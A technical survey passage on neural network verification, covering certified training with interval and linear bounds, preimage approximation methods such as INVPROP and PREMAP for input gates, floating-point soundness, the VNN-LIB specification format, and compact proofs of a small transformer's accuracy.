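*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes differentiable logic as the weakest way to train a network to satisfy a property. Training on interval bounds gives stronger guarantees, but for a much narrower range of specifications.

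### Training on interval bounds

Certified training usually concerns local robustness: the network should keep the correct label for every input within a radius ε of a training example. The standard loss for a classifier with outputs yᵢ and correct label t is

L = log( 1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − yₜ) ), summed over the wrong labels i

It rises with every difference yᵢ − yₜ. Replacing each difference by an upper bound therefore gives an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the region:

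L_IBP = log( 1 + Σ exp(upper limit of yᵢ − lower limit of yₜ) )

IBP stands for *interval bound propagation*, which computes these limits with the interval rules from the first section.

The toy network can serve as a classifier with two labels if the larger output wins. Take the example a = 1, b = 0.5 with correct label 2, and let both inputs move by up to 0.5:

| Quantity | At the example | Over the region |
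|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.5 | [0, 1.5] |
| h2 | 1.5 | [0.5, 2.5] |
| y1 = h1 − h2 | −1 | [−2.5, 1] |
| y2 = h1 + h2 | 2 | [0.5, 4] |
| y2 − y1, smallest value | 3 | −0.5 (bound) |
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.97 (bound) |

The bound of −0.5 is inconclusive, although the network is robust here. The difference y2 − y1 equals 2·h2, which is at least 1, so the true worst-case loss is 0.31.

Now let w be the weight of h1 in y1, which is 1 at the moment. As long as w is positive, the bound on y2 − y1 is 1 − 1.5w. The derivative of L_IBP with respect to w is

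1.5 / (1 + exp(1 − 1.5w)) = 0.93

A gradient step of size 0.5 reduces w from 1 to 0.53, which raises the bound on y2 − y1 from −0.5 to 0.2. Interval arithmetic now proves the label holds throughout the region. The ordinary loss would have changed w by only about 0.01, because its derivative is 0.02.

The network was robust before and after the step, but the step changed how much a simple analysis can prove about it. Certified training makes a network easier for its verifier to analyze, whereas the methods in the earlier sections have to work with the network as given.

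### Widening the region gradually

Training on the full region from the start usually fails. Interval bounds have a convenient second form, in which each box has a centre m and a radius r, and an affine layer with weights W and constants c maps them to

m′ = Wm + c and r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Consider a layer that sums 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1 in random order. Positive and negative terms largely cancel in the centre, which keeps roughly the size of its inputs, but the radius grows tenfold. After a few such layers the bounds contain almost no information about the example, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to shrink the weights.

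The usual remedy is to begin with ε = 0, where L_IBP equals the ordinary loss, and increase ε over many passes through the data. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the original schedule, which took hundreds of passes and also shifted weight from one loss to the other:

κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_IBP, with κ falling from 1 to 0

Later researchers shortened the schedule by choosing initial weights that keep the radius from growing, and many of them dropped κ as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues found that restoring and tuning κ gave the older methods much better results than anyone had reported for them.

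### From DiffAI to the current methods

In 2018, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced DiffAI, which computed bounds with boxes and zonotopes and differentiated through them to train the network. Gowal and colleagues showed the same year that plain intervals could outperform more elaborate bounds if the input region widened slowly enough during training. CROWN-IBP (2020) kept intervals for the hidden layers and used linear bounds for the output.

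Most of the later progress came from combining interval bounds with *adversarial training*, which searches each region for an input with a high loss and trains on that input. The search finds a real input, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst case, while L_IBP is an upper bound. The best recent methods aim between the two:

- SABR (2023) searches for a bad input and passes a small box around it through the network, instead of the whole region.
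- MTL-IBP (2024) uses the weighted sum α·L_IBP + (1 − α)·L_adv, where L_adv is the loss at the input that the search found.
- AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first trains a second network adversarially. The main network then learns to predict for each bad input what that teacher predicts for the unaltered image, and L_IBP remains as the other term.

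The standard test is CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 or 8/255 to each colour value. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that no allowed change alters the label. The first four rows of the table come from Kaulen and colleagues, who retuned each method and list two settings for it. The table shows the setting with the higher certified accuracy. The last two rows come from Melis and colleagues.

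| Method | 2/255: standard | 2/255: certified | 8/255: standard | 8/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2% | 56.0% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% | 60.9% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| SABR | 80.2% | 64.4% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| CC-DIST (also uses a teacher) | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |

In the eight years since IBP, certified accuracy has risen by nine percentage points at the smaller radius and by about half a point at the larger one. SortNet, a different architecture, does better at the larger radius, with 40.4%, because its design limits its Lipschitz constant in advance, but it does much worse than the recent ReLU methods at 2/255.

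Differences of half a point between the recent methods mean little, because retuning a method can change its results by more than that. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with older published settings of its rivals. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, AD-CERT certified 28.2% of images at a radius of 1/255, against 27.7% for MTL-IBP. After Kaulen and colleagues retuned MTL-IBP, it certified 30.7%, with almost the same standard accuracy.

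The figures are also somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings using results on the test images. This is common in the field, and they did it to keep their numbers comparable. When they instead chose settings using a held-out fifth of the training images, the results on CIFAR-10 got worse.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A network that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust and useless, as Singh and colleagues point out. Certified training doesn't go that far, but it moves in that direction. AD-CERT makes the loss easy to measure, because the teacher and the final network have the same architecture:

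| CIFAR-10 | Teacher, 2/255 | AD-CERT, 2/255 | Teacher, 8/255 | AD-CERT, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 88.7% | 79.2% | 73.6% | 53.7% |
| Correct despite a standard set of attacks | 72.4% | 68.4% | 42.0% | 36.7% |
| Certified accuracy | about 0 | 65.1% | about 0 | 35.8% |

The "about 0" figure comes from ten images for each teacher, and the verifier could not settle any of them within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The teachers may well be robust on most of the images that survived the attacks, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time. Making a network provably robust at 8/255 lowers its ordinary accuracy by 20 percentage points, on top of what the teacher already lost through adversarial training. The resulting network misclassifies nearly half of all unaltered images.

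### Why looser bounds often train better

Training with linear bounds has often produced worse networks than training with intervals, even though linear bounds prove more about a given network. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the problem to discontinuities. CROWN's usual rule for the lower line of a ReLU has one. If the input range is [−1.01, 1], the rule sets the slope to 0, and the lower bound on the neuron is 0. If a tiny weight change shifts the range to [−1, 1.01], the rule sets the slope to 1, and the lower bound drops to −1. The gradient does not reflect this jump. The interval rule, max(0, l), has no jumps, so its gradient is more reliable even though the bound is often looser.

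Mao and colleagues found that interval training also makes the intervals tighter. Since the radius grows with |W|, reducing L_IBP favours network weights for which the boxes are close to the true ranges. Training on other bounds does not have this effect. But interval training also restricts the network, which is one reason for the lost accuracy, so recent methods give intervals only a small role. Melis and colleagues tried multiplying L_IBP by factors between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. Lowering the factor at first improved both kinds of accuracy, but certified accuracy fell sharply when the factor was too low.

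The advantage of loose bounds depends on the radius. In the retuned comparison, CROWN-IBP clearly beat plain IBP at 2/255 but had slightly lower certified accuracy at 8/255. Its best settings retained more of the linear bounds at the smaller radius and almost none at the larger one.

### What interval analysis can and cannot prove

Interval bounds can be too wide by the same factor however small the input range is. For example, if a network computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), then for x in [−r, r] the intervals give [0, 2r], while the true range is [0, r]. A different network for the same function might give tighter bounds, so the theoretical question is whether a suitable network always exists.

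Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds that match the function's true range to within that tolerance on every box in the region. Accuracy and interval proofs are therefore compatible in principle. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network or that the network will be of a practical size.

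The same three researchers later proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a specification over those points that the network meets but interval analysis cannot prove. They proved a stronger result for networks with a single hidden layer. Given any robustness radius α below 1, there is a finite set of points, each at least 2 apart, for which interval analysis cannot prove that any such network classifies all of them robustly. The regions around these points don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists.

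These results are consistent because they differ in what is chosen first. In the first theorem, the function and the tolerance are fixed before the network is designed. In the three-point theorem, the network is fixed first, and the specification can then be the strictest one that the network satisfies. Neither theorem explains why certified accuracy at 8/255 has stopped near 36%. The cause could be the architecture, the optimisation or the amount of training data.

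### From a training bound to a guarantee

L_IBP is a sound bound only for the current weights and the region around one training example, so it may not hold after the next gradient step. Even if the average loss is low at the end of training, some examples can still have a high loss, and the network will be used on inputs outside the training set.

The newer losses are not upper bounds on the worst-case loss. On the toy network, L_IBP was 0.97 and the true worst-case loss was 0.31. If the search for a bad input returned only the original example, with its loss of 0.05, then MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 would give 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14, less than half the true value. This is harmless as long as nobody treats the training loss as a certificate.

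The guarantee comes from a verifier that analyses the trained network one test image at a time. Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Checking their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, took 1,311 hours. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the best settings unchanged. They recommend training networks that can be verified quickly instead of using more time on the last few proofs.

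A certified accuracy of 65% means that a sound proof exists for 65% of the test images. For new images, it is only an estimate of how often a proof will exist. With 10,000 test images, that estimate is uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way, and by more if the test set influenced the settings. Training does not provide a guarantee for a particular new image, so anyone who needs one has to run a verifier on that image during operation.

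Certified training could also be used for specifications that cover a whole region, like the car's. Interval bounds computed over the entire region at once would be useless. Even for the ideal controller y = p − 2c, they put y and 2c − p each between −9.75 and 9.75, and so their sum between −19.5 and 19.5, although it is always zero. Splitting the region into a grid of 16 × 16 boxes would be enough to prove the limit of 1.25 if the network's own interval bounds were tight. Training on all 256 boxes could then produce a proof for every input in the region. Cordeiro and colleagues call for research into how certified training might fit into larger verification systems such as Vehicle.

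Intervals can also bound the outcome of training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) keeps an interval for each network parameter throughout training, wide enough to cover every value the parameter could have taken if, for example, someone had tampered with part of the data. Each interval operation takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary one. The final intervals describe the set of networks that training could produce, which a verifier would still have to check against a specification.

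### Verification as a programming language problem

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that better algorithms alone will not make verification dependable. They say a complete system needs specifications with an exact meaning, a way to bridge the embedding gap, proofs that apply to the code that actually runs, certificates that a separate program can check, and support for training. Vehicle offers exact specifications, a bridge across the embedding gap, and support for training. In their table, α,β-CROWN, which wins the verification competitions, has none of the five features.

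The third item is a serious problem in practice. Verifiers usually analyse a copy of the network in the ONNX format, whose documentation does not define its operations mathematically. Jia and Rinard found inputs for which the floating-point network violates a property that a verifier had proved for the real-number version. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that verifiers of the real-number version cannot detect.

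Bounding rules also need an exact meaning, because a wrong rule corrupts both the training loss and the final proof. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* explains how the soundness check for ConstraintFlow, a language for writing such rules, covers networks that have not been built yet. The check represents only one neuron and its inputs, with symbols for all weights and bounds, and uses an SMT solver to determine whether correct bounds on the inputs always lead to correct bounds on the neuron. For example, if a programmer wrote the upper line of a ReLU as u·x/(u − l) and forgot the constant term, the solver could return the counterexample l = −1, u = 1 and x = 1, where the neuron is 1 but the supposed upper bound is ½. Because the argument applies to each neuron in turn, a network may have any number of layers, but the check limits the size of each layer, to 2,048 neurons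 in the main tests. It confirmed the rules of seven existing methods, including interval bound propagation, DeepPoly and CROWN, and found errors that the researchers had inserted at random, mostly within a second. It cannot handle rules for the sigmoid and tanh, since the solver's problem may then be undecidable. It also covers only the mathematics of a rule, not the rounding or the code of a library that implements it.

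Specifications have a standard format, VNN-LIB, which the annual competition uses. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its first version had no formal definition, could refer to only one network at a time, and could not refer to a dataset. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics could take thousands of lines in VNN-LIB. According to the slides for their conference talk, VNN-LIB also cannot state probabilistic properties. In the paper, they note separately that neural networks would benefit from a probabilistic specification language.

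Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, repair most of these faults. The new version has a formal syntax and meaning, which they have written out in Agda, and it allows several networks and constraints on hidden neurons. It also makes designers declare their number types, so a verifier may reason about real numbers only if the query permits it. Apart from a line with the version number, a query about the toy network looks like this:

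```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[1] 2.0))
```

The answer to a query still depends only on whether some input satisfies all the assertions. Here the answer is yes, because a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy them. It would be the same whether such inputs had a probability of 1/4, as they do under the uniform distribution, or one in a billion. The grammar has no construct for a distribution, so the new version, like the old one, cannot express FairSquare's hiring ratio or PV's violation probability. A probabilistic verifier could use VNN-LIB to check whether each box contains an unsafe input, but it would have to handle the distribution and the sum of the probabilities outside the standard. The proposed extensions that Roy and colleagues mention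 are for derivatives of networks and a common format for proof certificates.

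## Excluding unsafe input regions when the network runs

Even after certified training, a network usually has some inputs that lead to unsafe outputs and others that a verifier can't prove safe or unsafe. A deployed system can refuse both. GuBPI can represent this exclusion in a calculation, but enforcing it requires an *input gate*, which decides whether the system may act on the network's answer to an input. Building one requires knowing the *preimage* of the unsafe outputs, the set of all inputs that produce them.

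### Refusing too much instead of too little

Suppose again that y2 must not exceed 3 in the toy network. The preimage of the unsafe outputs is the region where a > 1.5, or 1/8 of uniform inputs, and interval bounds on four strips in b leave inputs with a between 1.25 and 1.75 undecided. The designer has two options:

| Gate | Inputs refused | Unsafe inputs accepted | Safe inputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
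| Refuse what is proved unsafe (a > 1.75) | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Refuse what is not proved safe (a > 1.25) | 3/16 | 0 | 1/16 |

Only the gate in the bottom row is sound. It refuses every input in an *over-approximation* of the unsafe preimage, a set that contains the whole preimage. The inputs it accepts therefore form an *under-approximation* of the safe inputs, a set that contains only safe inputs. Because the over-approximation also includes some safe inputs, a third of the gate's refusals are false alarms.

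This guarantee holds for any input distribution, so it holds even when an attacker chooses the input. But the false alarms vary with the distribution. If a follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.66, the same gate refuses only 2.9% of inputs, but about three in five of those refusals are unnecessary.

For this specification, the system could run the network without an input gate and discard any answer with y2 above 3, which would refuse exactly the unsafe eighth. Input regions are useful when a single forward pass doesn't reveal the danger, for example because a sensor may be wrong or the harm occurs several decisions later. They also let the designer see in advance which situations the system will refuse.

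### INVPROP: working back from unsafe outputs

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, an algorithm that over-approximates a preimage. For a chosen direction c, it computes a lower bound m on c·x over all inputs x with an unsafe output. Every unsafe input satisfies c·x ≥ m, so a gate can accept any input with c·x < m. The bounds for several directions together enclose the preimage in a convex shape with flat sides.

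Finding the best m exactly is NP-complete. INVPROP simplifies the problem by replacing each ReLU with linear bounds and moving the condition on the output into the quantity that it minimises. In the toy network, 3 − y2 is negative for every unsafe input, so for any multiplier γ ≥ 0,

smallest a among unsafe inputs ≥ smallest value of a + γ(3 − y2) among all inputs

CROWN's bound y2 ≤ a + 3 makes the expression on the right at least (1 − γ)a. Choosing γ = 1 gives 0, so no input with a negative a is unsafe. This smaller range for a tightens the bounds on the hidden neurons, which in turn tighten the bound on y2. Three rounds find the preimage exactly:

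| Range of a | Upper bound on y2 | Best γ | Unsafe inputs must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | a + 3 | 1 | a ≥ 0 |
| 0 to 2 | 1.5a + 1.5 | 2/3 | a ≥ 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 2a | 1/2 | a ≥ 1.5 |

The full algorithm also tightens the hidden neurons' bounds directly and uses gradient ascent to choose the multipliers. Ordinary bound propagation computes each layer's bounds from the layers before it. INVPROP also uses the condition on the output, so a change in any layer's bounds can improve the bounds in all the others. It therefore has to make repeated passes through the network. In one control problem, these passes shrank the volume of the enclosing shape by four orders of magnitude. The time needed to refine every layer grows with the square of the network's depth.

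Kotha and colleagues used INVPROP to compute shapes enclosing the states from which a controller would hit an obstacle up to ten time steps later. For a controller with two state variables and layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons, the shape for ten steps had 1.46 times the estimated volume of the true set and took 18 seconds to compute. The best earlier tool took 43 seconds and produced a shape 4,000 times too large. For a drone with six state variables, they report a region 257 times smaller than the earlier tool's, computed in a third of the time.

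A convex shape fits badly if the preimage has separate parts, because it also covers the space between them. In a test with two inputs and a preimage in two parts, the shape was 4.4 times as large as the preimage. Dividing the input square into four and enclosing the preimage in each quarter separately reduced the ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds. Such divisions may not scale to many inputs.

On the paper's largest network, which has 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs, INVPROP only helped the verifier α,β-CROWN prove robustness around given images and did not map the network's unsafe inputs. It raised the number of proofs from 48 to 54 among 116 difficult cases.

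### PREMAP: collecting safe pieces

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes both over- and under-approximations. To under-approximate the set of safe inputs, it finds a linear lower bound on each quantity that must not be negative. In the toy network that quantity is 3 − y2, which is at least −a, so every input with a ≤ 0 is safe.

PREMAP then splits the region, as PV does, but it can keep part of an undecided box, whereas PV has to decide each box as a whole. In the half where a lies between 0 and 2, for example, PREMAP keeps the inputs with a ≤ 1. The result is a list of non-overlapping polytopes.

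PREMAP uses random samples to estimate how much of the safe set is still uncovered in each region, and splits the region with the most uncovered. It also adjusts the slopes of the ReLU bounds so that the polytopes cover as many safe samples as possible. For networks with few inputs it splits the input ranges, and for images it splits on the signs of neurons, as BaB-prob does. The polytopes are sound whichever samples are drawn, but the coverage figures are estimates.

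The table shows under-approximations of the inputs that lead to a chosen action or label. For the three controllers in the middle, it gives the largest input region tested.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden layers | Coverage | Polytopes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 2 | 1 × 20 | 94.5% | 4 | 1.1 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 4 (one fixed) | 1 × 21 | 90.8% | 15 | 11 s |
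| Balancing a pole | 4 | 2 × 64 | 75.5% | 66 | 31 s |
| Landing on the moon | 8 | 2 × 64 | 75.1% | 97 | 76 s |
| Joining a lead aircraft | 8 | 2 × 256 | 75.0% | 677 | 590 s |
| MNIST, each pixel changed by up to 0.09 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 75.1% | 563 | 366 s |

An exact method took 53 minutes on the parking network and could not handle the three controllers. Zhang and colleagues set PREMAP to stop at 90% coverage in the first two rows and at 75% in the others. If inputs are uniformly distributed, a gate built from the 75% results would reject a quarter of the acceptable inputs.

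The MNIST result covers only changes to one image, so a gate for handwriting in general would need such a region around every image it might receive. Larger changes are also harder to cover. When an attacker could repaint a 4 × 4 pixel square in the centre, PREMAP reached only 43% coverage in about nine minutes.

### Newer preimage methods

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) extended PREMAP to convolutional networks in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. Their version, PREMAP2, prioritizes splitting the neurons with the loosest linear bounds and draws more samples when a region has too few. They tested it on photographs of traffic signs in which an attacker could repaint a rectangle of up to 6 × 6 pixels. On a convolutional network, PREMAP2 reached 90% coverage within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for PREMAP and 13% for PV.

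PREMAP2 can also weight inputs by their probability, but the probabilities it computes are not sound bounds. On a small FairSquare network, PREMAP2's average estimate of the rate of favourable decisions for men was 0.695, while PV proved that the rate lies between 0.678 and 0.688. Such an error would affect a gate's predicted false-alarm rate but not its safety.

Another PREMAP2 experiment comes close to a working gate. The network has two inputs and an extra output for data unlike its training examples. INVPROP had already divided the input square into certified outliers and probable non-outliers. By under-approximating the set of non-outliers, PREMAP2 added a third category, certified non-outliers, in about seven seconds. A system could accept the certified non-outliers automatically, refuse the certified outliers and examine the narrow band between them more closely.

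Other researchers give up certainty to get simpler regions. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, train decision trees on sampled inputs and take the boxes that appear to contain only inputs with the desired output. Their method, RF-ProVe, then draws n new inputs from a box and keeps the box if all of them pass, where

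n = ln δ / ln R

With R = 0.999 and δ = 0.001, n is 6,905. If less than 99.9% of a box has the desired output, the box has at most a 0.1% chance of passing this test. An accepted box may still contain unsafe inputs that an attacker could find. RF-ProVe skips the new draw if a box already contains n training samples. Those samples are weaker evidence than a new draw because the tree selected the box for having no counterexamples among them.

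Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, change the model instead. Their predictor, TRIO, outputs the smallest value among several functions, each of which rises with distance from its own centre. The inputs for which the prediction stays below a limit therefore form a union of ellipsoids, and computing each ellipsoid's size requires inverting a function of one variable. The region is exact for the learned predictor but not for the real quantity it predicts, and the method can't analyse an existing network.

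Unsafe regions can also guide training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses an approximate list of them when training networks that certify which states of a controlled system are safe.

### Three ways to check an input

**Looking up a precomputed region.** The gate tests whether the input lies in one of the stored polytopes. If it does, the output meets the specification, assuming exact arithmetic. The test is fast for small controllers. In the aircraft-joining task, each of the 677 polytopes has six linear conditions on eight inputs, apart from simple range limits. Testing them all takes about 32,000 multiplications, less than half as many as the network's own forward pass. The gate raises a false alarm when a safe input lies outside the stored region. Since the designer knows the region in advance, they can prepare a backup controller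 for the excluded states, and if the region is computed for ten steps ahead, that controller has time to act.

**Computing bounds around the current input** covers sensor errors and small attacks. Suppose y2 predicts a pressure that must not exceed 3, and each reading may be off by 0.1. A reading of a = 1.45 gives a prediction of 2.9, but the true a could be 1.55, for which the network would predict 3.1. Interval bounds prove safety for readings up to a = 1.3, and linear bounds prove it up to the true limit of 1.4.

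Computing interval bounds adds roughly the work of one or two forward passes, while a complete verifier may take minutes per image. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* offers a compromise by using samples to certify, with at least 99% confidence, input changes up to 3.6 times as large as worst-case methods can. At 99% confidence, a system that checks a million inputs could still issue up to 10,000 invalid certificates on average.

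At a radius of 2/255, the AD-CERT network for CIFAR-10 has a standard accuracy of 79.2% and a certified accuracy of 65.1%, so such a gate would refuse about 18% of the images that the network classifies correctly. Most of these refusals are justified if someone may attack, because known attacks succeeded on 10.8 of the 14.1 percentage points between the two accuracies, but all of them are unnecessary if there is no attacker. The gate would also accept a wrong label if the network gives every nearby image that same label. After a refusal, the system can take another, more precise measurement and repeat the check with a smaller radius.

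**Monitoring neuron values.** A monitor records the lowest and highest value of each neuron on a set of ordinary examples and raises an alarm when a new input produces a value outside these ranges. The check takes two comparisons per neuron during the forward pass. It detects unfamiliar inputs but guarantees nothing about the output. If the examples cover every toy input with a ≤ 1, both hidden neurons have a recorded range of [0, 2]. The input a = 1.6, b = 0 gives 1.6 for both neurons, so it raises no alarm, although y2 is 3.2.

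A verifier can make the monitor sound by choosing ranges for which the remaining layers always give a safe output. Limiting each hidden neuron to at most 1.5 keeps y2 from exceeding 3. But this monitor rejects a quarter of uniformly distributed inputs, twice as many as necessary, because it also excludes inputs for which one neuron is large and the other small.

If an ordinary monitor recorded N examples from the same distribution as a new input, the chance that the new input gives a new high or low for a given neuron is at most 2/(N + 1). With 60,000 examples and 1,000 neurons, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most 3.3%. An alarm means that the input is unusual, but the network's answer may still be right, so the natural response is to ask a person to review it.

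These checks prove nothing about what happens after the gate refuses an input. A photo-sorting program can give no answer, but a car still has to steer. The whole system is safe only if the backup controller or person can handle every situation the gate hands over. Frequent false alarms make this harder, especially for people, who may start to ignore them.

### Proofs about real numbers on floating-point hardware

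All the regions above describe a network that calculates with real numbers. The deployed network rounds, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. In single precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may change the order of a sum from one run to the next.

Such differences can invalidate a proof, as the networks with hidden backdoors showed, and research in 2025 confirmed this for deployed software and hardware. A gate that relies on the proof could then accept inputs it should reject.

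One reply is *outward rounding*, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This protects the bounds from the verifier's own rounding errors, but the deployed network's errors need a separate allowance. For a sum of n products wᵢxᵢ, a standard limit on the error, which holds for any order of addition, is

n·ε / (1 − n·ε) × Σ |wᵢxᵢ|

where ε is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. With 3,072 inputs, the allowance is 0.018% of the sum of absolute values. Adding it to the interval of every neuron makes the bounds valid for the deployed network, provided that they also cover the rounding in its other operations. In a small controller this widens the bounds only slightly, so the gate loses little coverage. If the hardware also stores running totals in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with an ε of about 0.004, then n·ε is about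 12 and the formula gives no limit at all.

A separate program can also check a certificate for each proof. This catches errors in the verifier, but the proof must still describe the arithmetic that the deployed system uses. That is easier if the system always uses the same hardware, software and order of addition, because the verifier then has to analyse only one computation. Fixing these usually makes the network slower, and someone has to repeat the analysis after every change to the software.

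Researchers disagree about how far these replies extend to large models. In a debate about provably safe AI, one sceptic offered to bet that a proposed verification project would not produce useful bounds, because graphics processors are not deterministic and number formats vary. A defender answered that a proof needs only intervals that are certain to contain the actual values, not an exact simulation. Another critic replied that for a language model with 405 billion parameters and 8-bit numbers, such intervals would become too wide to prove anything. Engineers would have to assume that rounding errors behave like random noise. This critic considers that assumption reasonable, but it does not provide a worst-case guarantee.

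The defender conceded that bounding such models directly may not be fruitful, and suggested that the AI instead write a small program or control policy and prove it safe. The critic expects systems restricted this way to be far less capable than their competitors.

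## Compact proofs: using an explanation of the network to shorten verification

The bounding methods in the earlier sections apply the same rules to every network and split the inputs when the bounds are too loose. Knowing how a particular network computes its answer can make splitting unnecessary. The toy network's second output, y2 = max(0, a − b) + max(0, a + b), equals the largest of 0, a − b, a + b and 2a. Since a is at most 2 and b is between −1 and 1, neither a − b nor a + b can exceed 3, so y2 exceeds 3 exactly when 2a does. This gives the violation probability of 1/8 in one step, whereas PV needed seven boxes.

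Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on trained networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it runs.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

Their network is a very small transformer with a single attention layer. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The goal is to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) equally likely sequences. This specification covers every input the network can receive, unlike local robustness.

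The trained networks all work in much the same way. Attention gives each number in the sequence a weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Each number then raises the score of the matching answer in proportion to its weight. The order of the numbers and a direct path from the last number to the output have only small effects.

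For the sequence 7, 50, 12, 49, the number 50 gets about 77% of the weight and 49 gets 23%. With the average strength of copying in these networks, the score for 50 is then about 12 points higher than the score for 49. For 49, 49, 50, 49, the weights are 53% and 47%, and the difference is only 1.5 points. The direct path typically contributes about 2.5 points to a score, so a proof has to account for it in sequences like the second one.

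### From brute force to short proofs

Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. The "cubic" proof checks fewer cases by using the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Take the sequence 7, 30, 50, 12, whose largest number is 50 and whose last is 12. Suppose the network is right on every sequence that has the same largest and last numbers and contains at most one other number, either 7 or 30. Two examples are 7, 7, 50, 12 and 30, 30, 50, 12. The network is then also right on the original sequence, which contains both 7 and 30. The program therefore needs to check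 only combinations of three values, at most 64³ of them, assuming the worst possible order for each.

"Sub-cubic" proofs avoid looping over every combination of three values. The network gives almost no weight to a number far below the largest, so the program uses a worst-case bound on what the network copies from that number instead of checking each case. The program also computes the direct path's worst-case effect once and applies it to every sequence.

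| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with the most simplified attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The last column estimates how many free numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the explanation.

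The averaging trick uses an explanation to tighten a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose a program needs the smallest value of f + g, where f = −y and g = y + z, with y between 0 and 10 and z between −1 and 1. Minimising f and g separately gives −10 − 1 = −11, which is too low because it uses y = 10 for f and y = 0 for g. Since g depends mostly on y, the program can subtract g's average over z, which is y, from g and add it to f. The two parts are then 0 and z, and the bound is −1, which is exact. In the network, this trick doubled the proved accuracy. It works only if someone knows which quantities hardly vary.

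The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The advantage grows with the length of the sequence. Going from four numbers to ten would multiply the number of sequences by 69 billion, but the number of operations in the cubic proof by only about six. The bound is the share of sequences on which the proof shows the network is correct, so an input gate could accept exactly those sequences.

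### Why shorter proofs prove less

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on the 151 networks and found that shorter proofs gave looser bounds. The bounds also depended on how well the explanation fit the network. Some of the proofs approximate the table of attention scores by its largest component, which depends only on the size of the number receiving attention. In a typical network, this component is about 620 times as large as the next. The larger this ratio, the more accurate the approximation and the tighter the bound from a proof of the same length. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

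We can therefore use a proof to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this because the bound measures accuracy and the proof's length measures simplicity. A table listing the network's answer to every input would be perfectly accurate, but its proof would be as long as a brute-force proof. A vague explanation might give a short proof with a bound close to zero.

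The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. Approximating each matrix separately takes less computation than approximating the product, and each approximation leaves a small error. But the proof has to cover the worst possible way these errors could combine, so its limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. This made the accuracy bound trivial.

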